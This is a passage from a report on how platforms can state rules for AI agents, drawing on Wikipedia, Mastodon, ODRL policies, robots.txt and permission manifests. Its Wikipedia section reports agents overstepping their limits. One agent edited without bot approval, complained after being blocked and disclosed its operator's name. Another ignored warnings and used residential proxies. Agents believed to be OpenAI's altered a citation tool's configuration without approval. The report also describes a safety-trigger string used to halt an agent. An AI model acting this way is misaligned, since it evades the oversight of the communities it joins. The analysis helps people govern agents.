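- "Fail" keeps it hidden and tells the operator why.

A community can govern changes to its policies in the same way. For example, it might require a two-thirds vote to raise R2's limit from 10 posts an hour to 20. Someone proposes the change, PolicyKit runs the vote, and the new policy takes effect if it passes.

Zhang and colleagues used the system to build a random jury, a multistage caucus, a reputation system and a procedure modelled on the way Wikipedia chooses administrators. These examples show that short programs can express quite different forms of government, but not that communities would use them for long or make better decisions with them. Because someone has to write the code, programmers could also have more influence than other members. Where members vote on rules, an operator with a hundred undisclosed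 accounts could vote to relax the rules for agents.

### Mastodon's separate servers

Mastodon communities can differ more than those on Reddit because each server's administrators set their own rules. An account can declare itself automated, and a program can fetch a server's rules from a standard address. But the rules are written in ordinary sentences, so an agent that talks to people on twenty servers may have to interpret twenty lists of rules.

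The server that Szell helps run can refuse accounts to agents under its "Only human users" rule, but an agent with an account on another server could still reply to its members. The administrators can block that agent or limit its whole server, which hides the server's accounts from people who don't follow them. They can also suspend the server, which ends all exchange between the two servers. Many Mastodon administrators blocked Gab, a social network popular with the far right, when it adopted Mastodon's software in 2019.

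Blocking a whole server gives its administrators a reason to control their users, and it doesn't require anyone to identify every offending account. It also cuts off innocent people, though fewer of them when bots are kept on a separate server. One such server was botsin.space, which closed in December 2024. Administrators elsewhere who wanted none of its bots could block that one server. But an operator who wants to avoid such a block can spread agents across many servers or start new servers.

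### Wikipedia's decisions on AI text and AI agents

Wikipedia's recent rules first addressed text that people had copied from chatbots. In August 2025, English Wikipedia's editors allowed suspected AI-generated articles to be deleted without the usual discussion. They later adopted a guideline against using LLMs to generate articles from scratch. In February 2026, they started debating whether their defences could cope with agents, and a case involving an agent arose within weeks.

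The account TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia in the first week of March and created several articles, mostly on AI safety. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers recognised one of the articles as AI-generated on 6 March. The account then disclosed that it was an agent built with Anthropic's AI model Claude and OpenClaw, software that lets a model act autonomously, and an editor blocked it.

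IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) reports that an AI agent blocked from Wikipedia admitted it had not applied for bot approval and described going ahead as a plausible interpretation of the rules. After the block, the agent posted a complaint that cited Wikipedia's policies on civility, harassment and personal attacks. Editors then stopped it from writing on its own discussion page. In a blog post, the agent called the original block fair.

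It was also unclear how far the operator had directed the edits. Gizmodo reported that, according to the agent's blog, somebody had told the agent to edit Wikipedia, but it had chosen the articles itself and made changes without human approval. The agent also volunteered what it claimed was its operator's full name. Wikipedia strictly restricts the disclosure of people's identities, and editors couldn't assume that the name was correct or that the operator had agreed to its publication.

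One editor tried to stop the agent with a string of characters designed to trigger Claude's safety features. The Wikipedian reported that this worked the first time but failed a few days later, after the operator apparently changed the agent's code. Blocking the agent's account was more dependable because it didn't rely on the agent's software, though it couldn't prevent the operator from opening another account.

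On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It had ignored warnings and used residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. Editors blocked that account too.

Both cases came before the stricter rule that editors accepted on 20 March. It prohibits using LLMs "to generate or rewrite article content", as quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Editors may still use them for copy-editing and translation, according to Semafor's *Wikipedia bans use of AI to ‘generate or rewrite’ articles* (2026). For copy-editing, they may ask for suggestions on their own writing and adopt some after reviewing them, provided the model adds no content of its own.

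Adair (2026) reported in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and that support for the rule was overwhelming. Lebleu, the editor who proposed it, told Adair that an agent could "run wild 24 hours per day" and cause more disruption than a person using an LLM.

The rule governs only what goes into an article. An agent that just moved pages between categories might generate no article text, but it would still need approval under the bot policy. In June, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales told AFP that agents could alert editors to news they might otherwise miss, but that he would not trust AI to edit directly (*Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says*).

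Some signs suggest that less AI-written text is arriving. Pangram, which makes AI-detection software, flagged about 20% of new articles and drafts in late 2025 and 15 or 16% in early 2026, according to Lebleu in IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI*. Lebleu acknowledged that the rule might explain the fall, but that models might also have become harder to detect. The rule took effect only in late March, which is another reason to be cautious about crediting it. Lebleu also said that Claude had sometimes declined to write a Wikipedia article because doing so would break Wikipedia's policies. In those cases a rule written for people restrained a model, though people can still use models without such restrictions.

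Editors have also added software checks. Since December 2025, an automatic filter has checked new edits for signs of AI-generated text, and in September 2026 another began checking for citations that may have come from AI. Since 24 September, English Wikipedia has also warned people who paste text containing traces of a major chatbot. An agent that submits text without pasting it into the editing window wouldn't get that warning.

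### Do the old bot rules cover agents?

Some Wikipedia editors argued that the existing rule on bot-like editing already covered AI agents. Others replied that the rule was aimed at speed and volume, and that an agent can easily edit at a human pace, as TomWikiAssist did. Both sides have a point. Wikipedia separately requires approval for automated editing at any speed, but volunteers have less reason to suspect an agent that edits slowly.

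Libera.Chat, a volunteer-run chat network, has had a similar dispute. Its rules require bots to get permission from a channel's operators before joining, and require people to assume that an LLM could take any action its software allows. Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) recorded that people continued to deploy agents without following these rules. Emails from several of the agents' administrators suggested that they thought the policy didn't apply to their software, so the staff discussed making it more explicit.

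In October, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, found a more serious problem. *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) reports edits by agents that the Foundation believed OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had operated. Nobody had sought approval for the edits. Almost all were tests in sandboxes, or practice areas, but a few changed the configuration of a citation tool, which the Foundation believed were attempts to use the tool to fetch data from other websites.

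English Wikipedia's policy allows a very small number of test edits in a sandbox without approval, so an operator who had disclosed the tests might have been able to defend some of them, but not the changes to the citation tool. The agents also crawled millions of pages, mainly on Wikipedia's sister projects Wikidata and Wikimedia Commons, and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to a Wikidata service. The Foundation said this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May. It found no evidence that the agents had compromised its systems or used them to coordinate.

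Wikipedia's approval process begins when a bot's operator comes forward, so volunteers know whom to contact if the bot goes wrong. In this case, the Wikimedia Foundation had to investigate before it could say whose agents these probably were. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reported that the Foundation called on AI companies to run their systems so that non-profit site owners could "easily identify" those systems and choose how they interact with a site's services.

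## How can a rule be written so that any agent can apply it?

Wikipedia's "bots" template can exclude a program from a page, but it can't limit how often the program edits or require a person to approve its edits. Rules like these need a richer notation. They also need more detail than most platforms provide, because an agent new to a platform can't fill in gaps from experience.

### The parts of a norm

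A norm has up to seven parts that an agent may need to know. The example forum's rules are short and sound clear, but they leave a good deal open:

| Part | What it settles | What the forum's wording leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modality | Whether the norm permits, prohibits or requires something | Does R2 grant ten posts an hour, or only set a ceiling? |
| Addressee | Who has to follow it | Does R2 apply to each account, or to all of an operator's accounts together? |
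| Action | What they do | Is a reply a post under R2? Is an edit? |
| Target | What they do it to | Does R5 cover medical advice outside the health community? |
| Condition | When the norm applies | Can the agent's own operator give the approval that R5 requires? |
| Deadline | By when they must act | Does R1 require the label before the first post, or within a day? |
| Consequence | What follows a breach | If an agent breaks R3, should it delete the message, report itself or expect a ban? |

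Two agents could reasonably fill these gaps in different ways. Consequences matter even to well-behaved agents, because an agent that breaks a rule by mistake needs to know how to put it right.

Not every norm needs all seven parts. R4 has no deadline, for example, because it applies for as long as the agent has an account.

### The Open Digital Rights Language

The most widely adopted web standard for writing such rules is the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL). It began as a way to express licences for digital media, and organisations that exchange data now use it to state what others may do with that data. W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* (2018) defines its main elements:

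- Permissions and prohibitions each cover an action on an asset, which can be a film, a dataset, a service or anything else with an identifier.
- A duty is ODRL's term for an obligation. It can stand alone or be a precondition of a permission, such as paying before playing a song.
- A constraint is a comparison that has to hold for a rule to apply, such as "the date is before 1 January 2018".

Each rule can also name an assigner, who issues it, and an assignee, who has to follow it. A deadline is a constraint on the date.

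ODRL expresses consequences as further duties for the party at fault. In one of W3C's examples, a person who distributes data without crediting the source has to accept tracking. R3 could similarly require an agent that sends a forbidden message to delete it and tell a moderator. A ban fits this scheme less well because the platform imposes it and the agent has nothing to do.

### Three of the forum's rules in ODRL

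The policy below encodes R2, R3 and R5. A complete version would expand the names that begin with "forum:" into web addresses.

```
{
  "@type": "Set",
  "uid": "forum:agent-rules",
  "profile": "forum:profile",
  "conflict": "prohibit",
  "assigner": "forum:owners",
  "assignee": "forum:agents",
  "permission": [
    {
      "uid": "forum:R2",
      "action": "forum:post",
      "target": "forum:all-communities",
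      "constraint": [{
        "leftOperand": "forum:postsInPast60Minutes",
        "operator": "lt",
        "rightOperand": 10
      }]
    },
    {
      "uid": "forum:R3-exception",
      "action": "forum:sendPrivateMessage",
      "target": "forum:moderator-inboxes"
    }
  ],
  "prohibition": [
    {
      "uid": "forum:R3",
      "action": "forum:sendPrivateMessage",
      "target": "forum:other-inboxes"
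    },
    {
      "uid": "forum:R5",
      "action": "forum:post",
      "target": "forum:health-community",
      "constraint": [{
        "leftOperand": "forum:approvedByPerson",
        "operator": "eq",
        "rightOperand": false
      }]
    }
  ]
}
```

R2 permits a post if the agent has made fewer than ten in the past sixty minutes ("lt" means "less than"). R3 becomes a prohibition for ordinary members' inboxes and a permission for moderators' inboxes.

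R5 has to be a prohibition here. As a permission, it would have no effect, because R2 already permits posts in every community and an agent needs only one permission. But R2 permits some posts that R5 prohibits, so the policy needs the line "conflict: prohibit", which gives prohibitions precedence.

R5 makes approval a constraint on each text because a duty attached to a permission, though it might seem more natural, could be read as needing to be fulfilled only once. Bonatti, Fornara and Harth point out in *Some Open Issues Concerning the Semantics of ODRL 2.2* that ODRL doesn't specify whether fulfilling a duty once is enough for all later actions. It should be enough when the duty is to register on a website, but not when it is to pay for each film. If it were enough for approval, a person who approved one health post would permit all the agent's later ones.

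Suppose an agent that has posted nine times in the past sixty minutes wants to post an unapproved reply about a dose in the health community. An evaluator, the software that applies the policy, takes in the policy, the request and what W3C's draft on formal semantics calls the state of the world. Here that means the agent's post count and the reply's approval status. The evaluation then runs as follows:

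1. Nine is less than ten, so R2's permission is active.
2. The agent belongs to "forum:agents", the action is a post, and the health community is one of the forum's communities. R2 therefore permits the reply.
3. Nobody has approved the text, so R5's prohibition is also active, and it covers the reply.
4. The "conflict" line gives precedence to the prohibition, and the evaluator denies the request.

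If a person approves the text, R5 becomes inactive and the reply goes through as the agent's tenth post. Other requests turn out like this:

| Request | Rule that applies | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A private message to an ordinary member | R3 | Denied |
| A private message to a moderator | R3's exception | Permitted |
| An eleventh post within sixty minutes, about travel | None | Neither permitted nor prohibited |
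| A vote | None | Neither permitted nor prohibited |

### Terms the forum has to add

ODRL has standard terms for actions such as playing, printing and archiving, but not for voting or sending a private message. A community can define new actions in a profile, which is a published extension of the vocabulary, but must place each one under an existing action. The forum could put "post" under ODRL's general action "use", and "reply" under "post", which would settle whether R2 covers replies.

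Under W3C's text, a permission or prohibition on a broad action also applies to the narrower actions it includes. Salas, Pareti and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL*, accept this for permissions but consider it debatable for prohibitions. So a forum that prohibits posting in a community would do well to mention replies explicitly.

Profiles can also prevent new agents from using a policy, because software has to stop processing any policy whose profile it doesn't recognise. If a forum uses its own profile, a newcomer that follows the standard strictly couldn't apply the forum's policy. An LLM agent could read the plain-English definition that W3C recommends for each new term, but it would again be interpreting prose, though much less of it. A profile shared by many platforms would work better. W3C's *ODRL Initiative* page already lists draft profiles for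 AI and for data spaces, and a group of platforms could write one for posting, voting and messaging.

The evaluator may also need background facts. *Denotational Semantics for ODRL* (2026) gives the example of the Bavarian State Library, which permits non-commercial use of certain digitised manuscripts within Europe. According to the paper, an evaluator without a knowledge base has only strings it can't compare, so it returns "unknown" and ends up blocking legitimate requests. The example forum would have the same problem if it opened a cardiology community without declaring it part of the health community.

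### What should silence mean?

The policy above doesn't reliably enforce R2. An agent's eleventh post matches no permission and no prohibition, so the limit holds only under a closed default, which denies whatever the policy doesn't mention. An open default would allow the post. As Bonatti and colleagues note, ODRL has no way to state which default a policy uses.

W3C's draft leaves the default to an optional setting in the evaluator. If the forum and a visiting agent apply the same file with different settings, the agent's evaluator could allow an eleventh post that the forum's rejects. The forum can prevent this by adding a prohibition on posting once the count reaches ten, so that R2 holds under either default.

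That repair works only for actions the owners have thought of. A closed default stops an agent from opening a second account when no rule mentions it, but it also stops the agent from reporting an abusive post or correcting its own mistake unless a rule permits it. If the forum introduces polls, a closed default bars agents from using them until somebody writes a rule allowing it, while an open default admits agents immediately.

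A closed default seems better for anything that other people see or receive, because an agent that the forum wrongly refuses can ask a moderator, but nobody can undo the annoyance of a thousand unwanted messages. The forum could still add a general permission to read.

### Which rule should win?

ODRL offers three settings for conflicts between permissions and prohibitions. Permissions override prohibitions under "perm", and prohibitions override permissions under "prohibit". Under "invalid", the default, a conflict voids the whole policy.

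Suppose the forum had instead written R3 as a ban on all private messages from agents plus a permission to message moderators. The health community's moderators are tired of automated messages and add their own ban. An agent then notices a dangerous dose in a post and is about to message a moderator.

| Setting | What happens to the message | What else happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "perm" | The evaluator permits it | The health community's ban has no effect |
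| "prohibit" | The evaluator denies it | Agents can't message moderators anywhere on the forum |
| "invalid" | No valid policy remains to decide it | R2 and R5 disappear as well |

Most people would apply the more specific rule. The exception for moderators would override the forum's general ban, and the health community's ban would override the exception, so agents could message every moderator except those in the health community. None of the three settings produces this result.

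A single author can avoid the problem by writing rules that don't overlap. The encoding above does this for R3 by separating moderators' inboxes from everyone else's. Avoiding overlap is harder when the health community writes its own policy. ODRL lets that policy inherit the forum's rules, but the policy also inherits the forum's conflict setting. If the forum chose "perm" and the community chose "prohibit", any conflict between their rules would void the combined policy. A profile can define another setting, such as "the most specific rule wins", for software that recognises the profile.

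Sometimes different parties write the conflicting policies. In Kampik and colleagues' vaccination scenario, John is registered at a clinic in one state but wants to be vaccinated in another, and each state has its own health policy. In an example from Bonatti and colleagues, a music provider requires a €2 online payment that the customer's bank may forbid. ODRL provides no way to declare which actions fall under which policy, and no guidance on how overlapping policies should interact.

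### Would two evaluators agree?

*A Policy Profile for Croissant* (2026) observes that ODRL defines what a policy contains but leaves implementers to decide how to apply it. Pucella and Weissman's *A Formal Foundation for ODRL* (2006) had to resolve several ambiguities in an early version before giving it a formal semantics, an exact mathematical definition of what each expression means. The paper also showed that working out whether a permission follows from a set of statements is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Even a forum with five rules needs to avoid ambiguity, though it is too small for speed to be a concern.

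Salas and colleagues turn policies into database queries over a log of events. In their basic version, a log violates a policy if any of these is true:

- The log contains an event that matches none of the policy's permissions.
- The log contains an event that matches one of its prohibitions.
- The policy contains an obligation that no event in the log matches.

These definitions are easy to program, but the first has the odd effect that an agent can violate a policy by fulfilling an obligation. In the worked example, Bob must read a book before time 3 and reads it at time 2. This fulfils his obligation but violates the policy because no permission covers it. Bonatti and colleagues treat an action that fulfils an obligation as compliant with the policy that requires it, so Bob's reading would comply under their definitions.

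The two teams also differ on obligations that apply to a group. According to Salas and colleagues, an earlier formalisation by Bonatti's team requires every member to fulfil such an obligation, while their own requires only one member to do so. Under the second reading, if the forum wrote R1 as an obligation on the group "agents", a single labelled bot could satisfy it for everyone.

Bonatti and colleagues presented their list of problems at a W3C workshop on ODRL's future in July 2026, and W3C's semantics for ODRL is still a draft. In the meantime, a forum could publish a few sample requests with the expected results, much as the draft does. An agent's developer could then check that their evaluator gives the same results.

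### Earlier languages for agents

Several older languages were better suited to agents than ODRL in some respects. KAoS, from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, described actors and actions in an ontology, a formal account of concepts and their relationships. It could detect conflicts between policies before they took effect and resolve them by priority. Rei, which Lalana Kagal and colleagues developed at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, let policy authors state which rules took precedence and let one agent delegate a right to another. OWL-POLAR, by Murat Şensoy and colleagues, gave each policy conditions for starting and expiring. To test whether two policies could ever conflict, it constructed a situation in which both applied. All three were mostly confined to research projects and demonstrations. Outside the web's own standards, *A Policy Profile for Croissant*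 points to XACML, an access-control language that has specified named methods for combining conflicting rules since the early 2000s. XACML policies are normally kept alongside the system that enforces them, so a visiting agent wouldn't ordinarily see them.

### Why P3P failed

A well-designed policy language can still fail if people have little reason to use it honestly. The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which became a W3C recommendation in 2002, let websites describe in machine-readable form what personal data they collected and why. A browser could compare this description with its user's preferences and warn the user or block the site's cookies.

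Internet Explorer was the only major browser that made much use of P3P. It read a short version of each policy and blocked some cookies from sites whose policy was missing or unsatisfactory. Sites therefore had a reason to publish whatever got their cookies accepted, and faced little risk if it was false. In 2010, Pedro Leon, Lorrie Cranor and colleagues checked the short policies of 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176. Thousands of sites used the same invalid policy, which people had recommended online as a way around the blocking. Google's short policy was an English sentence saying that it was not a P3P policy. Internet Explorer still accepted the cookies because it ignored terms it didn't recognise. W3C declared P3P obsolete in 2018.

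A forum that publishes rules for agents has less reason to lie than those websites did, because it is describing what it wants from others, not what it does itself. Operators have a weaker incentive to take part, since reading the rules takes effort and may stop an agent from doing something profitable. They are more likely to adopt the system if reading the rules also saves trouble, for example by helping an agent avoid posts that the server would reject. That is a reason to begin with rate limits and other rules the forum already enforces, perhaps in a simpler format such as a permission manifest. An evaluator that handles unknown terms as P3P did could also treat nonsense as permission. ODRL's instruction to stop at an unrecognised profile is inconvenient but avoids this problem.

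### Rules that resist definition

The main objection to formal rules is that they leave out what platforms care about most, because terms such as "spam" and "harassment" depend on context. An insult between friends may be harmless, and a polite message can be threatening if it is the fiftieth that day. The platforms that Makhortykh and colleagues studied also meant different things by "spam".

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a similar problem in 1958 with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers roller skates or a toy car. More definitions would help with the skates, but new doubtful cases would keep turning up.

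The objection is right about complete definitions, but a platform can formalise the clear cases and refer the rest to a person. The forum could prohibit an agent from posting the same link in more than three communities a day, and hold other suspicious promotions for a moderator. R5 already works this way. The evaluator only checks whether a person has approved the text, so it doesn't have to judge whether medical advice is sound.

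This approach has drawbacks, because referrals take up moderators' time and a spammer who knows the limit can post a link in exactly three communities. The forum would therefore still need a general ban on spam, written in ordinary language, that moderators could apply to conduct just inside the limit. With that ban in place, an honest agent couldn't be certain that its first three posts were welcome, although it would know that a fourth was forbidden.

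### Can language models translate written rules?

Few moderators will want to write ODRL by hand. In *From Instructions to ODRL Usage Policies*, Mustafa, Nadgeri and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write ODRL policies from plain-English instructions and an adapted version of ODRL's documentation. They reported accuracy of up to 91.95%, but on only 12 test cases, all about sharing cultural data.

In *AgentODRL*, Zhong, Huang and Du (2025) used 770 cases and divided the work of turning text into ODRL among several LLM agents. One agent resolves references between clauses, another splits a text into separate policies, and a third writes the ODRL. A validator returns any formal errors for correction. On their scoring scale, the output captured 97.9% of the original meaning when GPT-4.1 wrote the ODRL and 72.4% when the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano did.

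Those scores are probably too high. LLMs both listed the points that a translation should contain and judged whether it contained them. Gemini 2.5 Pro also generated most of the 770 cases by varying 70 originals, so the test was less varied than its size suggests. But the models tested are now old, and current ones may well do better.

Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, ran a more informative test on 714 sentences from real software requirements. They translated the sentences into policies that follow an access-control standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, not ODRL. The LLM only fills in a fixed template that records who may, must or must not do what, and under which condition. Ordinary software builds the policy from that template. The system then writes each rule back in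 English and asks an LLM whether the original sentence states it.

The translations were faithful to 95.7% of the sentences, including some with minor problems, but only 77.0% had no problems at all. The researchers graded the translations themselves with an LLM's help, without seeing which system had produced each one. Only 44.5% exactly matched an annotator's version, largely because people can write the same rule correctly in several ways.

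If every sentence had the same independent 4.3% chance of a serious error, a forum with five one-sentence rules would have about a 20% chance of at least one serious error. The check that writes rules back in English reduces this risk. It sent about 75 of the 714 sentences to a person and caught 26 of the 31 serious errors.

Checks of a policy's form are much weaker. Habib and colleagues took 120 correct policies, each altered to make one permission too broad, for example by covering a patient's whole record instead of an identification number. An earlier system's structural checks found only 11 of these errors, because a rule that grants too much can still be well formed.

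Errors can also arise after a correct translation. The software that enforced the policies couldn't check conditions, so in its ordinary form it would have granted 98 of 715 permissions even when the original text did not. The researchers recommend leaving such permissions out and letting the application check their conditions. On the example forum, a system that lost the condition in R5 could let an agent post any medical advice. It makes sense for the forum to translate its rules once, have a moderator check the result, and test it with an unapproved health post.

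## What can a site publish today to tell agents what they may do?

If a forum wrote its rules in ODRL, visiting agents would still need software to evaluate them. Simpler files are easier for agents to process. The oldest, robots.txt, dates from 1994 and contains instructions for crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages for search engines and other services.

### What robots.txt can express

A site puts the file at its root address, where any crawler can find it. The example forum's file might look like this:

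```
User-agent: ExampleSearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /messages/
Disallow: /vote/
Crawl-delay: 30
```

ExampleSearchBot may fetch every page. All other crawlers should keep out of the two listed directories and wait 30 seconds between pages. Sites commonly add a delay like this, but it isn't in the official protocol. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, published that protocol in 2022.

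The format has few other terms. If the forum's members vote by loading an address under "/vote/", the file happens to cover R4. But it can't limit an agent to 10 posts an hour or require a person's approval, because it deals only with fetching pages.

*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* attributes the success of robots.txt to its simplicity and to the interests of the parties involved. A site owner needs only a text file, and crawler developers already have software that reads it. Search engines need pages to index and most site owners want people to find their sites, so both gain from cooperating. Scraper operators who want as much data as possible have no such reason to follow the file.

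### How far crawlers obey it

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested whether bots complied with robots.txt at Duke University. They recorded visits to 36 of the university's websites over 40 days in early 2025, including visits by 130 bots that identified themselves. On one busy site, they also changed the robots.txt file every two weeks. The first version restricted almost nothing. The second specified a 30-second delay between requests, the third allowed most bots into only one section of the site, and the last disallowed the whole site for most bots. The last two versions exempted eight bots, mostly from search engines.

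The table gives the share of behaviour that complied with each restriction, for some of the types of bot in the study:

| Type of bot | 30-second delay | One section only | Stay out entirely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search-optimisation crawlers | 65% | 83% | 64% |
| AI assistants | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| AI search crawlers | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| AI data scrapers | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| Headless browsers | 4% | 28% | 1% |
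| Average of all types in the study | 62% | 31% | 26% |

The figures for the delay overstate compliance, because many bots already waited that long between pages before the file included the delay. The figures for the full ban may understate compliance, because the researchers left out bots with fewer than five visits under any version of the file. A bot that read the ban once and stayed away would not have been counted as complying.

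Compliance varied considerably between bots, and a promise to respect robots.txt did not reliably predict it. Anthropic's ClaudeBot complied fully with both of the stricter files, while ByteDance's Bytespider, which had made no such promise, almost never complied. Apple says Applebot respects robots.txt, but only 4% of its requests complied with the full ban. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User, which accounts for the AI assistants' figures in the table, mostly ignored the partial restriction but always obeyed the full ban.

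Some of the disobedience may have come from impostors, since a bot can give any name. Kim and colleagues found that visits under the names of 18 well-known bots occasionally came from unexpected networks, a sign of impersonation. There were few such visits, for example 33 of the 9,103 under Googlebot's name, but the university's own filters may have removed other impostors first.

A site also can't expect quick results when it changes robots.txt, because fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers consistently re-read the file within a week.

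The study measured reading, not posting, and its data come from one university more than a year ago. Its result for headless browsers, which run without a visible window, is still worrying for a forum because many LLM agents use them to operate websites. The headless browsers in the study were probably mostly anonymous scrapers, so LLM agents might not behave as badly, but the result shows that a site can't identify a well-behaved agent by the browser it uses.

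### How agent-permissions.json works

*Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, by an independent group of researchers at Oxford, Stanford, Microsoft and elsewhere, proposes a file to cover what robots.txt leaves out. A site publishes this file, called a permission manifest, at a known address to tell agents what they may do on the site.

By default, an agent looks for the manifest at "/.well-known/agent-permissions.json", in a directory that web standards reserve for files of this kind. A page can also link to a different manifest, which overrides the default for that page.

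The main part of the manifest is a list of resource rules, which govern what an agent does to particular elements of a page. Each rule has up to four parts:

- A verb names the type of interaction. There are 16 options, including "read_content", "click_element", "submit_form" and "upload_file".
- A selector picks out the elements, using the same notation with which web designers style a page. For example, ".vote-button" matches every element that the designer has put in the class "vote-button".
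- A value of true or false allows or forbids the interaction.
- Optional modifiers add conditions: a rate limit, a cap on simultaneous actions, permitted hours, or confirmation by a person.

Software can check these rules without a language model. When an agent tries to click something, the code that connects the agent to the browser first checks the manifest and blocks the click if a rule forbids it.

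Some rules aren't tied to a particular button. For instance, a site may want agents not to impersonate an administrator, which they could do in any text box. The manifest lists such rules as action guidelines. Each consists of "MUST", "MUST NOT", "SHOULD" or "SHOULD NOT" followed by an ordinary sentence, sometimes with another about exceptions. The agent's developer adds these guidelines to the model's instructions, but the model might not follow them. A hostile site could also use them to manipulate an agent, so the paper recommends treating them as untrusted text.

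The manifest can also list APIs that do the same job as the web pages. The paper encourages agents to use an API where one exists, because API calls are more reliable and easier to monitor than clicks through pages.

The detailed specification, in the Lightweight Agent Standards Working Group's *agent-permissions.json* repository, adds a required field called "strict", which has no equivalent in ODRL. If the field is true, an agent may do only what the resource rules allow, and if it is false, the agent may do anything they don't forbid. The specification also treats unknown verbs as forbidden, which avoids the mistake that made P3P easy to cheat.

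The paper's list of manifest fields differs slightly from the repository's. It omits "strict" and makes resource rules mandatory, while the repository makes them optional. A site owner who worked only from the paper could publish a manifest that fails the repository's validity check, in which case agents should treat the file as absent.

### The forum's five rules as a manifest

The paper's examples include a limit of 10 clicks an hour on a "post" button, a ban on private messages except to administrators, and a requirement to put "_bot" in usernames. Three of the forum's rules closely resemble the paper's examples, so the format should suit the forum well.

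```
{
  "metadata": {
    "schema_version": "1.0.0",
    "last_updated": "2026-10-01T12:00:00Z"
  },
  "strict": true,
  "resource_rules": [
    { "verb": "read_content", "selector": "*", "allowed": true },
    { "verb": "follow_link", "selector": "*", "allowed": true },
    { "verb": "set_input_value", "selector": "textarea",
      "allowed": true },
    { "verb": "submit_form", "selector": ".post-form",
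      "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": {
        "rate_limit": { "max_requests": 10, "window_seconds": 3600 }
      } },
    { "verb": "submit_form", "selector": ".health .post-form",
      "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": {
        "rate_limit": { "max_requests": 10, "window_seconds": 3600 },
        "human_in_the_loop": true
      } },
    { "verb": "submit_form", "selector": ".message-form",
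      "allowed": false },
    { "verb": "submit_form", "selector": ".message-form.to-moderator",
      "allowed": true },
    { "verb": "click_element", "selector": ".vote-button",
      "allowed": false }
  ],
  "action_guidelines": [
    { "directive": "MUST",
      "description": "Label the account as a bot before posting." },
    { "directive": "MUST NOT",
      "description": "Post in the health community unless a person has read and approved the exact text." }
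  ]
}
```

The first three resource rules let an agent read, follow links and type. A working manifest would also have to allow routine steps such as logging in and scrolling. It would also have to let the agent tick the box that applies the bot label, or "strict" would prevent the agent from complying with R1.

Suppose an agent tries to submit a reply in the health community. Two rules match the form. When rules have the same verb, the specification gives priority to the one with the more specific selector, as in web design. The rule for ".health .post-form" therefore applies, and the agent's software asks a person to confirm before it submits the form. For the same reason, the exception for moderators overrides the ban on messages. None of ODRL's three conflict settings could do this when the two rules overlapped.

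| Rule | Form in the manifest | What software can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1: carry a bot label | Guideline | Nothing, because a resource rule can allow or forbid an action but can't require one |
| R2: at most 10 posts an hour | Resource rule | The number of posts by one running agent |
| R3: no private messages, except to moderators | Two resource rules | Everything, if the page marks moderators' message forms |
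| R4: no voting | Resource rule | Everything, as long as the agent uses the web page |
| R5: a person approves health posts | Resource rule and guideline | That a person confirmed, but not that they read the text |

R5 also loses some of its meaning, because the specification describes the confirmation as coming from the agent's user. A forum that wanted a moderator's approval would have to say so in a guideline.

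The software should record breaches of guidelines, with an error for "MUST NOT", a warning for "SHOULD NOT" and a note for "SHOULD". The specification doesn't list "MUST", the directive R1 needs. In any case, the record is kept on the agent's side, so the forum wouldn't normally see it.

### Testing the manifest against awkward cases

The rate limit is the weakest part of this encoding. The specification applies it "for the agent instance", which means one running copy of an agent. An operator with 1,000 agents could therefore publish 10,000 posts an hour while every agent complied. The manifest has no field for an operator or for a total across accounts. The specification also doesn't define when an instance begins, so if a developer's software starts a new one for each task, the count could reset each time.

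Even a single agent might exceed 10 posts an hour. The manifest needs a separate rule for the health community that repeats the limit, and the specification doesn't define whether the two rules share a count. If they don't, an agent could post 10 times in the health community and 10 times elsewhere in the same hour.

A more basic problem is that resource rules apply to elements of a web page, and an agent that posts through an API doesn't interact with those elements. The manifest's entry for an API contains an address and a description, but has no field for a rate limit or for approval. R2 and R4 would therefore not apply to an agent that took the paper's advice and used the forum's API, unless the forum repeated them as guidelines or enforced them on the server. Enforcing them on the server would be better, since the server can count posts made through either the web page or the API.

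Every agent receives the same rules because a resource rule has no field for naming the agent it applies to. A forum therefore can't use a single manifest to let a trusted moderation bot post more often than a newcomer. The paper mentions rules for different classes of user as a possible extension. For now, the server could link to a different manifest when a trusted account is logged in, but the site would have to maintain each version.

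**Communities.** The health community can use the link on a page to point to its own manifest. This manifest replaces the forum's, so the moderators would have to copy all the general rules and update them whenever the forum changed one. ODRL has trouble with conflicts, but it does let one policy inherit from another. Many platforms also don't let volunteer moderators edit the part of a page where the link belongs.

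A redesign can break these rules. Suppose the forum's designers rename "vote-button" as "reaction". The rule for R4 now matches nothing. The default still forbids the click if "strict" is set to true, but if it is set to false, agents can now vote and nobody at the forum receives a warning. Renaming "post-form" under the strict setting would stop compliant agents from posting, which is inconvenient but easy to notice.

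The working group has built a tool that crawls a site, finds the elements that match a plain-English policy and writes the manifest. A site could run it again after every redesign. The group has also written a Python library that applies manifests on the agent's side. The paper presents both as evidence that the format is practical. They are reasonable evidence that the engineering is practical, but they don't show how often the tool picks the wrong button or whether ag
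developers would use the library.

### Rival formats

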